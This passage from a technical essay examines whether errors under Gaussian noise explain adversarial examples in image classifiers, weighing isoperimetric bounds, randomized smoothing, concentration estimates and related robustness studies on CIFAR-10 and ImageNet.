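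One set of experiments fits the calculation less well. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wanted to show that random noise is a poor way to detect adversarial weakness. They trained small networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found the smallest successful attack they could on each picture. They then tried 2,000 random changes, each up to ten times as long as that attack. For the typical pair of classes, the network misclassified about 41% of the successfully attacked test pictures under at least one of the random changes.

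The remaining 59% resisted every random change, which supports their point. But if the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, random changes of this size would have succeeded on only about three pictures in 100,000. Curved boundaries or an attack that overestimated the distance could explain the difference. For CIFAR-10, a moderate overestimate is enough. If the nearest error were at 60% of the distance the attack found, a picture with a flat boundary would have about a 50% chance of being misclassified at least once in 2,000 tries.

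This explanation is harder to accept for the two ImageNet networks tested. Random changes up to ten times the length of the attack fooled one network on 2.5% of the photographs on which the attack worked, and the other on 1.4%. A flat boundary would make such failures likely only if it were less than a tenth of the attack's length from the photograph. For this small share of photographs, either the attack missed a much closer error, as the search for a poodle missed the indri, or the boundary is far from flat.

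No one seems to have published a repeat of Ford and colleagues' distance measurements on networks from 2024 to 2026. *PRBench* (2025) measures how well 229 trained models, on seven datasets, resist adversarial changes and how likely they are to stay correct under random ones. But it is meant to compare training methods, and the evidence for the half-space formula still comes mainly from the five networks of 2019.

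## Does the bound explain vulnerability or only set a minimum for it?

The isoperimetric bound is an upper limit on the median distance from noisy pictures to the nearest error. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate in noise, the limit is 0.23, so any classifier with that error rate is somewhat vulnerable. But the theorem allows errors to be much closer than that, and it does not bound the distance from the clean picture to an error.

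Ford and colleagues write that small changes to noisy pictures can produce errors "only because test error is nonzero". They mean that, at the error rates networks have in noise, most noisy pictures must be close to an error. This makes error in noise sufficient for nearby errors. "Only because" suggests that it is also necessary, but it doesn't follow that a classifier with no errors in noise would have no errors nearby. Two artificial error sets show how much the noise error rate leaves undetermined. Both use pictures with 3,072 pixel values, as in CIFAR-10, and noise at σ = 0.1.

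### A shell and a grid

Suppose a classifier is right about every picture within a distance of 5.71 of the clean one and wrong about everything farther away. Call this error set the shell. Noisy copies lie at a typical distance of 5.54, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so 1% of them land in the shell and the noise error rate is 1%. A typical noisy picture is about 0.17 from the nearest error, which is inside the limit of 0.23. But the clean picture is 5.71 from the nearest error, nearly 25 times as far as the half-space formula predicts.

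A classifier would behave like this if its label depended on how much grain a picture had and not on the pattern. A noisy picture is already almost too grainy, so a little more grain causes an error, but an adversary who starts from the clean picture has to add all the grain.

At this noise error rate, the errors cannot all lie farther from the clean picture than the shell does. If there were no errors within 5.71, every noisy copy beyond that distance would have to be an error to make up the 1%. The noise error rate therefore guarantees only that some error lies about as close to the clean picture as the noisy copies do, which is almost useless. For the panda, it guarantees an error within about 31 of the clean photograph, but PGD found an image misclassified as a poodle at 0.189.

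A classifier's only errors could be single points, arranged on a regular grid with a spacing of 0.001 along each of the 3,072 axes. Gaussian noise has zero probability of landing exactly on a grid point, so the noise error rate is zero. Yet each pixel value is at most 0.0005 from the nearest grid value, so every picture is within 0.0005 × √3072, or 0.028, of an error. The typical distance is about 0.016. The theorem puts no upper limit on this distance, because −σΦ⁻¹(μ) grows without limit as μ falls to zero.

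A real network's errors may fill regions rather than isolated points, so suppose each grid point grows into a ball of radius 0.01. Balls of that size have so little volume in 3,072 dimensions that noise would land in one less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries, and no test with random noise would find an error. The theorem would still allow a median distance of more than 3.7, but a typical picture would be about 0.006 from an error. The grid is close to the rare but densely scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues guessed at in 2013.

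We can also add the grid to a flat boundary at 0.23. The noise error rate is then 1%, and every picture has an error within 0.028. A noise error rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any adversarial distance from almost zero to 5.71.

To predict a distance near 0.23, we must also assume that the boundary is nearly flat out to where the noise lands. This assumption rules out the shell, which puts errors much farther away, and the grid, which puts them much closer. Ford and colleagues' measurements support it for the networks they tested, though PGD may have missed closer errors. But it is an empirical finding about trained networks and doesn't follow from the properties of noise alone. The noise account therefore derives the adversarial distance from two facts, and we can ask why either one holds.

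The 2019 measurements are poor evidence of a flat boundary around the clean picture if they show only that noisy pictures are nearly as far from errors as the theorem permits. With the shell, the median distance from noisy pictures to errors is 0.17 and the theoretical limit is 0.23, a gap that would be easy to miss in a scatter plot. Distances from clean pictures are better evidence, because the shell and the half-space differ there by a factor of almost 25.

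### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee at the clean picture without assuming a flat boundary, but it requires a different classifier. The original network labels many noisy copies of a picture, and the new classifier, called the voted classifier here, returns the most common label. Other researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this method before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the strongest possible one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

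If the original network mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then the voted classifier keeps the correct label under every change to the clean picture with an ℓ2 length below

σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ).

Because the bell curve is symmetrical, this equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the expression in the isoperimetric bound. At an error rate of 1% with σ = 0.1, it is again 0.23. This is the greatest possible median distance from noisy pictures to an error for the original network, but the least possible distance from the clean picture to an error for the voted classifier.

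The guarantee follows from what an adversary must do to change the vote. Changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. With two classes, the vote changes only when at least half of the copies in the moved cloud are errors. The noise error rate fixes how much of the original cloud the errors can occupy, so the adversary gains most if they occupy the points whose probability under the moved cloud is highest relative to the original. This ratio depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of the move, and it is highest for the points farthest along. Those points form a half-space whose flat boundary is at right angles to the move.

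In this worst case, errors make up a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ‖δ‖/σ)

of the moved cloud, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. The share reaches one half when ‖δ‖ equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ). No other arrangement of errors lets the adversary succeed with a shorter change. The half-space is therefore the worst case for the voted classifier, although it is the best case for noisy pictures shown to the original network.

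With many classes, the guarantee can be larger, because errors split among several wrong labels leave each of them further behind the correct one. If p is the share of noisy copies with the correct label and q is the largest share for any wrong label, the guaranteed distance is half of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). If 60% of the copies are right and the most common wrong label has 10%, the distance is 0.77σ, compared with 0.25σ if all the errors shared one label.

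Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any original network, so it also applies to the artificial error sets. The table compares these sets with a half-space for two classes and σ = 0.1.

| Error set of the original network | Noise error rate | Original network: clean picture to nearest error | Original network: median noisy picture to nearest error | Voted classifier: clean picture to nearest error |
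|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 1% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Shell | 1% | 5.71 | 0.17 | about 1.4 |
| Grid | 0 | at most 0.028 | about 0.016 | no errors |

Voting removes the grid, because no noisy copy lands on it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes the general effect as smoothing out jagged regions of the original boundary. With the shell, voting makes the clean picture less safe. Moving the picture by about 1.4 puts half of its noisy copies beyond 5.71, so the vote is wrong at a distance where the original network is still right.

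Cohen and colleagues prove that voting does not change the predictions of a two-class linear classifier, the half-space case, and that the guaranteed distance is then the exact distance to the boundary. Voting would also leave a trained network's predictions unchanged if its boundaries were perfectly flat.

If voting made a real network much more robust, that would count against flat boundaries, but the published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' voted classifiers were much more robust than an ordinary network of the same design. However, the networks used for voting were trained on noisy pictures and the ordinary network only on clean ones, so either the voting or the training could account for the difference.

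Nobody can compute a network's noise error rate exactly, so the guarantee relies on an estimate from samples. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each picture through the network and estimated the error rate cautiously, leaving at most a 0.1% chance that the stated distance was too large. This took 110 seconds for one ImageNet photograph. Even if the network labels every copy correctly, a distance of 4σ requires on the order of 100,000 copies, because a much smaller sample can't show that errors are rare enough.

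Their 2019 results show how much accuracy on clean photographs is lost when robustness has to come from accuracy in noise. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the voted classifier labelled 67% of clean photographs correctly, and for 49% it was provably correct under every change up to a distance of 0.5. To guarantee a distance of 3, they needed σ = 1, which lowered clean accuracy to 44%, and only 12% of photographs had the guarantee. Even 3 is less than 5, the distance below which Ford and colleagues could see almost no change in their test photograph.

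Cohen and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work, including that of Ford and colleagues, which looked for a relationship between a network's tolerance of noise and its own resistance to adversaries. A low error rate in noise makes the voted classifier robust, but it doesn't guarantee that the original network is robust, because that network's boundary might contain something like the grid.

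### Does error on natural pictures force vulnerability?

Ford and colleagues' case would be far stronger if mistakes on ordinary photographs forced nearby errors the way mistakes in noise do, because we could then reason directly from the usual test error. Test error does force nearby errors in an artificial task with two concentric spheres. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest that their theorem allows.

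Unlike points on a sphere, real pictures vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated this with two flat boundaries for handwritten digits. The first, which defines their hypothetical error set, cuts across the direction in which digits vary most. Its errors cover 1% of digits and lie at an average distance of 6.59. The second cuts across a direction in which digits hardly vary. Its errors cover only 0.01% of digits, but their average distance is 0.084, nearly 80 times closer. With flat boundaries in Gaussian noise, which has the same spread in every direction, a lower error rate always means a greater distance.

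Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how much vulnerability a given error rate on clean pictures makes unavoidable. For a chosen error rate, they looked for a set that contains at least that share of the pictures and whose enlargement (the set plus everything within reach of it) contains as few as possible. Any classifier with that error rate has at least as many pictures in or within reach of its errors as the smallest possible enlargement contains, so that number is the minimum vulnerability.

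A search over error sets of any shape could overfit by picking out isolated training pictures. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore allowed only simple shapes and checked the results on separate test pictures. For ℓ∞ changes, they covered the densest clusters of pictures with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. For ℓ2 changes, they built the error set from balls. They then compared their results with those of published attacks on networks that other researchers had designed to be robust.

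| Pictures and permitted change | Error on clean pictures | Share of pictures successfully attacked | Estimated forced minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 12.7% | 53.0% | 29.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 1.2% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 up to 1.5 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 2.1% |

The true gaps may be wider than these estimates. An attack can miss errors, so the networks may be more vulnerable than the table shows. The search for error sets can miss a better set, so the forced minimum may be lower than estimated. Only sampling error could make the estimated gaps too wide.

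Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, showed that a weak search was the reason the forced minimum for ℓ∞ changes on MNIST was close to what attackers achieved. That match had seemed to support the idea that ordinary test error explains vulnerability. They restricted the search to half-spaces and looked for boundaries across directions in which the pictures vary a lot. They first tried this on artificial Gaussian data, where in theory a set containing half the data must contain at least 84.13% of it once enlarged. Their search found a set that grew to 84.18%, whereas every set the earlier method found grew to cover all the data.

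On MNIST, again with changes of up to 0.3, Prescott and colleagues found a half-space that covers 1.25% of digits and grows to only 1.75%, compared with 7.2% for the earlier method. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, a set covering 5.2% of pictures grows to 6.3%, compared with 18.1% for the earlier method. Clean error of about 5% therefore forces roughly one extra percentage point of vulnerability. They conclude that the geometry of natural pictures is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability.

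Similar results hold for ℓ2 changes, the kind the isoperimetric bound covers. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set that contains 5.14% of CIFAR-10 images and grows to only 5.83% when each image can change by up to 0.49 in ℓ2 distance.

Like the shell, these artificial classifiers are possible in principle, but nobody has shown that training could produce them. A network that labels nearly all pictures correctly is unlikely to get every picture in some easy, unambiguous region wrong. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, made this objection and tried to correct for it, using labels that many people had given to the CIFAR-10 test pictures. They scored each picture by how far people disagreed with its official label. If 60% of people choose the official label and 30% choose the most popular alternative, the score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3, or 0.7.

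Robust networks tended to make mistakes on the ambiguous pictures. The pictures they got wrong had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with below 0.1 for all test pictures. Zhang and Evans then repeated the search, allowing only error sets with an average score of at least 0.17. For changes of up to 8/255, they estimated that a classifier with 8% clean error can be robust on at most about 82% of pictures, compared with 90% in the search that ignored labels. The best network at the time was robust on 66%.

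After we subtract the 8% error rate on unchanged pictures (the clean error), the limit that ignores labels forces about 2 percentage points of additional vulnerability, and the limit that takes labels into account forces about 10. The best network of 2021 had about 26. The ambiguity of some pictures therefore accounts for a good part of the additional vulnerability, but clean error still leaves more than half of it unexplained. Networks have improved since then, which narrows the gap without raising the forced minimum.

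These findings do not contradict Ford and colleagues, whose argument never relied on clean error, but they do rule out explaining adversarial examples by ordinary test error alone. They also make the results in noise more impressive. The minimum vulnerability forced by the error rate on clean pictures is far below what attackers achieve, whereas Ford and colleagues found distances close to the theoretical limit for noisy pictures, so the noise error rate leaves much less vulnerability unexplained.

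### What should an explanation supply?

Even if the noise error rate and the near-flatness of the boundary together predict the adversarial distance well, whether they explain adversarial examples depends on what we want from an explanation. An explanation should at least identify a cause, predict what happens if we change something, and account for the particular errors that occur.

Being able to calculate one quantity from another does not show that the second causes the first. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not cause the height. Similarly, Ford and colleagues used the half-space formula to calculate the adversarial distance from the noise error rate, while Han and colleagues used it in the other direction, to predict the noise error rate from distances estimated at the clean picture. Because the formula works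 in both directions, it cannot alone show that either quantity causes the other.

Adversarial examples and errors in noise belong to the same error set, which training produces as a whole. Explaining their cause therefore requires explaining why training puts the decision boundary where it does. The features account is an attempt to explain this by fragile patterns in the data.

The noise account does better on predictions, but they are firm in only one direction. For any network, if a new training method moves errors away from noisy pictures, so that the median distance rises above d, the noise error rate must fall below Φ(−d/σ). Lowering the noise error rate doesn't guarantee that errors will move away, because the new network might resemble the grid. The prediction that they will depends on the boundary staying nearly flat throughout the change.

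In Ford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both increased the average distance to the nearest error and the networks' tolerance of noise, as the account predicts. But Gaussian augmentation had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. An intervention can therefore change the relationship between the two quantities, so we can't be sure in advance how much a given improvement in noise tolerance will increase the distance. The voted classifier does have a guaranteed minimum distance, which rises whenever the original network makes fewer errors in noise.

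The account is weakest at explaining which errors occur. An overall noise error rate doesn't distinguish a panda misclassified as a poodle from one misclassified as an indri. We can easily fix part of this by counting the noisy copies that receive each wrong label. The half-space model then gives a separate distance for each label, and so predicts which wrong answers an adversary will reach most easily. We can also average the misclassified copies to estimate the direction in which the boundary lies. But these measurements only describe where the boundary is, and don't explain why the network's nearest wrong label for this panda is indri.

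Defenders of the noise account can reply that this standard is too high. Science often makes progress by showing that two puzzles are the same. When Benjamin Franklin showed that lightning was electricity, people learned something important about lightning, although nobody could yet say what electricity was. Gilmer and colleagues' result for the spheres is progress of this kind. Errors in noise are also less mysterious than adversarial examples seemed in 2013. We expect a network to do worse on pictures unlike those it was trained on, and we can count its errors in noise without searching for them.

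This reply is persuasive as an explanation of why errors lie within 0.25 of a photograph when heavy noise so rarely causes any. A nearly flat boundary in a space with many dimensions has exactly this effect, so a researcher who looks for some special defect is probably wasting effort. The reply is less persuasive about why the network makes errors that people don't make, because merging the two puzzles doesn't answer that question.

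The reply also assumes more for photographs than for the spheres. On the spheres, the theorem applies to the same points that the network has to classify, so it links the two puzzles whatever the boundary looks like. For a clean photograph, the link depends on the boundary being nearly flat. If networks had boundaries like the shell, they would make just as many errors in noise, but clean photographs would have no adversarial examples nearby.

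## Can accuracy in noise and adversarial robustness come apart?

If error in noise fully explains adversarial examples, two networks with the same error rates in noise should be equally vulnerable to them, and a network that tolerates noise better should also resist them better. We can check this by comparing networks trained in different ways.

### Training on noise and training on attacks

Ford and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on three kinds of noise. Speckle noise is stronger where a picture is brighter, shot noise simulates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixel values with extreme ones. The table shows each network's accuracy on the test pictures, averaged over five severity levels.

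| Training | Speckle noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 82.8% | 68.8% |
| Gaussian augmentation, σ up to 0.1 | 91.1% | 91.8% | 81.5% |
| Gaussian augmentation, σ up to 0.4 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.5% |

Gaussian augmentation with σ up to 0.1 beat adversarial training by 9 points on speckle and shot noise, but adversarial training protected better against PGD.

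Adversarial training lowers accuracy in general, which probably explains part of the gap in noise. On the mildest level of artificial fog, which hardly lowered the ordinary network's accuracy, the adversarially trained network labelled about 87% of pictures correctly and the noise-trained one about 92%. That difference of about 5 points on almost clean pictures is roughly half of the 9-point gap in noise.

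Averages like these can rank two networks in opposite orders even when the half-space formula is exact. Suppose network A mislabels 13% of clean pictures and has a flat boundary 0.5 away from each picture it labels correctly, while network B mislabels 5% and has its flat boundary 0.2 away. Suppose also that noise never corrects a mislabeled picture. At σ = 0.1, A labels 87% of noisy pictures correctly and B about 93%, so B is more accurate in noise even though A's boundary is 2.5 times as far away.

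The distance measurements on clean pictures are better evidence against the claim that test error in noise fully explains adversarial examples, because they compare noise tolerance and adversarial distance on the same pictures. The adversarially trained network's errors were farther from these pictures than its noise tolerance implied, and differences in clean accuracy can't account for that.

Ford and colleagues put more weight on what adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation have in common. Adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise by more than 23 points, and Gaussian augmentation gave some protection against PGD. Adversarial training also increased the distance from noisy pictures to the nearest error, and they attribute most of that increase to its lower error rate in noise. The networks were already close to the isoperimetric limit, which is the greatest distance possible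 at a given error rate, so this distance could hardly have grown unless the error rate fell.

### A cheap check on defences

Ford and colleagues also looked at defences that had already failed to protect ImageNet networks, including JPEG compression, rounding pixel values to fewer levels, and randomly resizing and padding the picture before it reaches the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2018 that such defences keep a search like PGD from getting the slopes it follows, so it finds fewer errors even though the errors are still there.

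None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas training on noise raised it from 40.3% to 67.5% on average. Counting errors in noise doesn't require slopes, so a defence can't pass this check merely by disrupting the search for adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues argue that the inventors of the failed defences could have found the problem by running this check, and that we should be very sceptical of any defence that improves only resistance to small changes.

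As a warning sign this seems right to me in spirit but it is no proof either way.

A defence that works can fail the check. The MNIST network that resists small changes, for example, would fail because it does worse in noise. A network can also pass the check and still be easy to attack.

### An apparent case of independence

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two attributes are independent. They trained six networks of a common design, ResNet-18, to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, with ten thousand photographs of each. One network had ordinary training. Another trained on ten everyday disturbances, including Gaussian noise, blur, rotation and loss of contrast. The other four trained on adversarial examples, each network using a different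 method to find them.

The score is a network's accuracy on disturbed pictures divided by its accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy. This removes most of the effect of clean accuracy that complicates the CIFAR-10 comparison. The last column gives the score against a PGD search with full access to the network.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Average of ten disturbances | PGD |
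|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Ten everyday disturbances | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial, three other searches | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.27 to 0.38 |

The conclusion that accuracy under disturbances and adversarial robustness are independent is based on the average score across ten disturbances. Adversarial training left that average almost unchanged because gains on some disturbances offset losses on others. Adversarial training with PGD, for example, raised the score for blur from 0.78 to 0.94 and lowered the score for reduced contrast from 0.87 to 0.75. All four adversarially trained networks improved on Gaussian noise, the disturbance that the noise account is about.

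The result in the other direction fits the noise account much less well. The network trained on everyday disturbances and the one trained with PGD scored nearly the same in Gaussian noise, 0.96 and 0.95, but PGD attacks succeeded almost every time against the first and a little over half the time against the second. A network's score in noise therefore doesn't determine how vulnerable it is to attack.

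However, accuracy in noise doesn't determine the error rate for each picture, which the half-space formula needs. Two networks can both keep 95% of their accuracy in noise while their error rates on the pictures they still classify correctly differ enormously. The attacks were also large. They changed each pixel value by between about 1 and 13 steps out of 255, and on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels even the weakest has an ℓ2 length of about 2. Training could have moved the nearest errors from a distance of 0.2 to 1 with hardly any effect on accuracy under these attacks.

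*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the share of pictures that a network labels correctly as the permitted change grows from zero. Such a curve would show whether the everyday disturbances had increased how far a picture can be changed before the network mislabels it.

### How rare are errors close to a picture?

If a test checks only whether any harmful change exists, a defence that removes 99% of them scores no better than one that removes none. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, wanted a measure that would show the difference. The share of small ℓ2 changes that succeed is far too small to estimate by trying random ones, so they measured a related quantity. They picked a random direction, restricted PGD to changes within a certain angle of it, and found the smallest angle at which PGD succeeded. They called the average of these angles adversarial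 sparsity. A larger average means that errors are harder to find.

In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction is almost parallel to any given flat boundary. To reach a flat boundary at distance d with a change of length ε, an adversary has to turn the change towards the boundary by an angle whose sine is d/ε. Olivier and Raj allowed changes of length 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and found an average angle of 0.18 radians, or about 10 degrees, for an ordinary network. That angle corresponds to a flat boundary at a distance of about 0.09.

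With such a boundary, only about one in 10²³ random changes of length 0.5 would cause an error. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, which is about eleven times as long, would cause an error 18% of the time. The half-space model therefore predicts that a network can be practically perfect under small random changes and still be very vulnerable to adversarial ones.

Olivier and Raj also found gains that don't show up in the usual measure, the share of pictures that withstand an attack. An augmentation method called RICAP, which pastes together pieces of four training pictures, raised the angle from 0.180 to 0.272, while that share stayed at zero. If the boundary is flat, the distance to the nearest error grew from about 0.09 to about 0.13. Blending pairs of pictures (Mixup) lowered the angle to 0.157 when they used it on all the training pictures. JPEG compression and smoothing, both failed defences,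 also lowered the angle, which agrees with the check in Gaussian noise.

One of Olivier and Raj's results does point to a curved boundary. If the boundary were flat, the angle should fall steadily as the permitted length grows. For an adversarially trained network, the angle instead peaked slightly at 0.5, the length of the changes used in its training. Olivier and Raj suggest that training had removed some errors from the sphere of that radius but left others inside it. Errors beyond a flat boundary can't be arranged this way. Unless PGD worked less well at that length, adversarial training had bent the boundary, and the noise error rate would then be a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error.

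### Tolerating most changes instead of all

Someone worried about accidents rather than adversaries may not care whether a single harmful change exists. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that adversarial robustness is not necessarily a valid measure of robustness to changes that occur by chance. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) builds a training method on a similar idea. A network counts as robust on a picture if at most a chosen share ρ of the permitted changes cause an error. As ρ approaches zero, this approaches the worst-case requirement.

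They calculated the gap between the failure rate under this requirement and the error rate of the best ordinary classifier in a simple task. A linear classifier has to separate two classes of points that follow Gaussian distributions around opposite centres, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The permitted changes have an ℓ2 length of at most ε. For any fixed ρ above zero, the gap shrinks towards zero at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions, but for ρ = 0 it does not shrink.

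The reason is again the geometry of caps. In 3,072 dimensions, a classifier can tolerate 99% of random changes to an input even when a flat boundary is only about 0.04ε away.

Suppose the classes are equally common, their centres are each 2 from the boundary, and ε is 1. The best ordinary classifier mislabels 2.3% of points. It fails on 2.5% if it must tolerate 99% of the allowed changes, and on 15.9% if it must tolerate all of them. With a million dimensions, the 2.5% would drop almost to 2.3%, but the 15.9% would not change.

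The requirement is easy to meet because it is weak. To keep a flat boundary even half of ε away in 3,072 dimensions, we would have to set ρ below 10⁻¹⁹⁰. No realistic limit on the error rate under small random changes protects against an adversary who can make changes of the same length.

On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. They compared their method with ordinary and adversarial training.

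| Training | Correct on clean pictures | Correct under at least 99% of random changes | Correct under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Their network scores 6 points higher than the adversarially trained one under random changes and 46 points lower under attack. Much of the 6-point lead comes from higher clean accuracy. Of the pictures each network labels correctly when clean, the adversarially trained one passes under random changes on 97.6% and theirs on 94.4%, so by this count adversarial training does better under both random changes and attack.

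The comparison with ordinary training is stronger evidence that accuracy in noise and adversarial robustness can differ, but a flat boundary could produce this result too. Relative to clean accuracy, the new method raised the pass rate under random changes from 84% to 94%, but did not improve resistance to PGD at all. These random changes have a standard deviation of about 0.018 per pixel value, so a flat boundary only 0.042 from the picture keeps the error rate down to 1%. An adversary who may change every value by 8 steps can move the picture as much as 1.7 towards a boundary. The nearest errors could therefore be several times farther away than they were originally, and PGD would still reach them.

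The pass rates are also approximate, because Robey and colleagues tried only 100 random changes on each picture. A picture with a true error rate of 2% would pass about 40% of the time.

### When a tiny error rate saves the account

When a vulnerable network seems to make no errors in noise, defenders of the noise account can reply that the noise may have been too light. This is a good reply because it leads to a prediction that could be wrong. A tester can increase σ until errors are common enough to count, then use the formula to predict the adversarial distance.

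However, heavier noise produces images farther from the original picture, where the boundary may have a different shape. Studying light noise directly requires measuring very small error rates. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted multi-level splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones.

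The method starts with a batch of randomly changed pictures. For each picture, it subtracts the network's score for the right label from its highest score for any wrong label. The picture is an error once this difference reaches zero. The method keeps, say, the tenth of the batch with the largest differences, copies them to refill the batch, and changes each copy at random without letting its difference fall below the level already reached. It then repeats the selection. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth, so estimating an error rate of 10⁻²³ takes about 23 rounds, whereas direct sampling would take more than 10²³ tries.

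This allows a sharper test of flatness. If PGD finds an error at distance 0.09, a flat boundary implies a specific error rate among random changes of length 0.5, and splitting could in principle measure the actual rate. Splitting works only if the scores begin to shift toward a wrong answer as a picture approaches an error, so it could miss an isolated pocket of errors for much the same reason that PGD could.

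Webb and colleagues also had to decide when to stop, because their procedure would run forever on a network with no errors in the permitted region. They set a minimum probability and reported anything below it as zero. This is sensible for an engineer who can accept some risk, but a reported zero can't show that an adversary would find no errors.

Very low error rates in noise don't always support the noise account. Suppose 100,000 noisy copies of a picture at σ = 0.1 produce no errors. The noise error rate is then very probably below 3 in 100,000, which would put a flat boundary at least 0.4 away from the picture. If PGD finds an error at distance 0.1, the half-space model fails for that picture even if rare errors went undetected, because a flat boundary at that distance would have produced about 16,000 errors.

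Any classifier whose errors fill a region of any size has a nonzero error rate in Gaussian noise, because the noise has some chance of landing in that region. A defender could rely on this nonzero rate, however small, to maintain that adversarial examples are merely test error in noise. But that claim would then fit every possible adversarial example at every distance, even the grid of tiny balls. No measurement could count against it, and it would no longer explain why errors are as close as they are.

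### What to expect as networks improve

Better networks make fewer errors in noise, but if their boundaries are flat, the distance from a picture to the nearest error grows only slightly. Even if the noise error rate at σ = 0.1 fell from 1% to 0.01%, an attack allowed to make changes of length 0.5 would still succeed on every picture. The noise account is therefore compatible with accuracy that rises in noise but stays at zero under attack. To test the account on newer networks, researchers would have to report error rates in noise and adversarial distances for the same pictures.

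The studies discussed here don't settle whether accuracy in noise and adversarial robustness rose together in the large vision models of 2024 to 2026. Olivier and Raj's comparison of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from 2020 and 2021, hints at how progress happens. The networks withstood ℓ2 changes of length 0.5 on about 60% to 82% of pictures. On the pictures that remained vulnerable, the angle stayed between 0.51 and 0.59 and was not clearly larger in the more robust networks. Olivier and Raj think the better methods mainly protected pictures that were already close to robust and left the harder ones about as vulnerable as before.

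More recent evidence for a link comes from much smaller networks. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They recorded how an inner layer's output changed when they disturbed the input. They then added random noise with the same pattern of variation to that layer and retrained the layers after it.

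Noise patterned on the effects of Gaussian noise protected against a strong form of PGD about as well as noise patterned on the effects of the attack. Under a weak attack, accuracy was 69% with the Gaussian pattern and 72% with the attack pattern. Under a strong attack, it was 33% and 25%. Noise patterned on the effects of most everyday changes to the picture gave little or no protection. Random noise and attacks therefore seem to disturb this layer in overlapping directions, as we would expect if the same nearby boundaries explain the errors from both. The attacks came from a standard software library, and an attack designed around the added noise might have lowered accuracy further.

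## Do predictive but fragile features explain what the noise account leaves open?

The noise account takes a network's errors in noise as given. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) objected to this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They accept that adversarial vulnerability follows naturally from a given tolerance of noise, but observe that Ford and colleagues and Fawzi and colleagues "do not attempt to justify the source of" that tolerance.

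"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" proposes the features account, which holds that pictures contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network uses these patterns along with the ones people use. An adversary can then exploit them by making that small change.

### When is a feature fragile?

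Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that takes a picture and returns a number, such as a measure of how pointed an animal's ears are. They shift and scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature f is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least ρ, where ρ is above zero. The product y·f(x) is positive when f(x) has the same sign as the label.

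Suppose an adversary makes the permitted change δ to each picture that lowers y·f(x + δ) the most. The feature is γ-robustly useful if the average of these lowest values is at least γ, where γ is again above zero. A useful feature is non-robust if the adversary can push the average below zero. For example, ear shape might have a usefulness of 0.6, which the adversary can lower only to 0.5. A faint texture in the fur might have a usefulness of 0.3, which the adversary can lower to −0.2, so that the texture tends to indicate the wrong class.

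Ordinary training rewards the use of texture as well as ears, because both improve accuracy. Adversarial training measures accuracy after the adversary has changed the image, and relying on texture then lowers accuracy.

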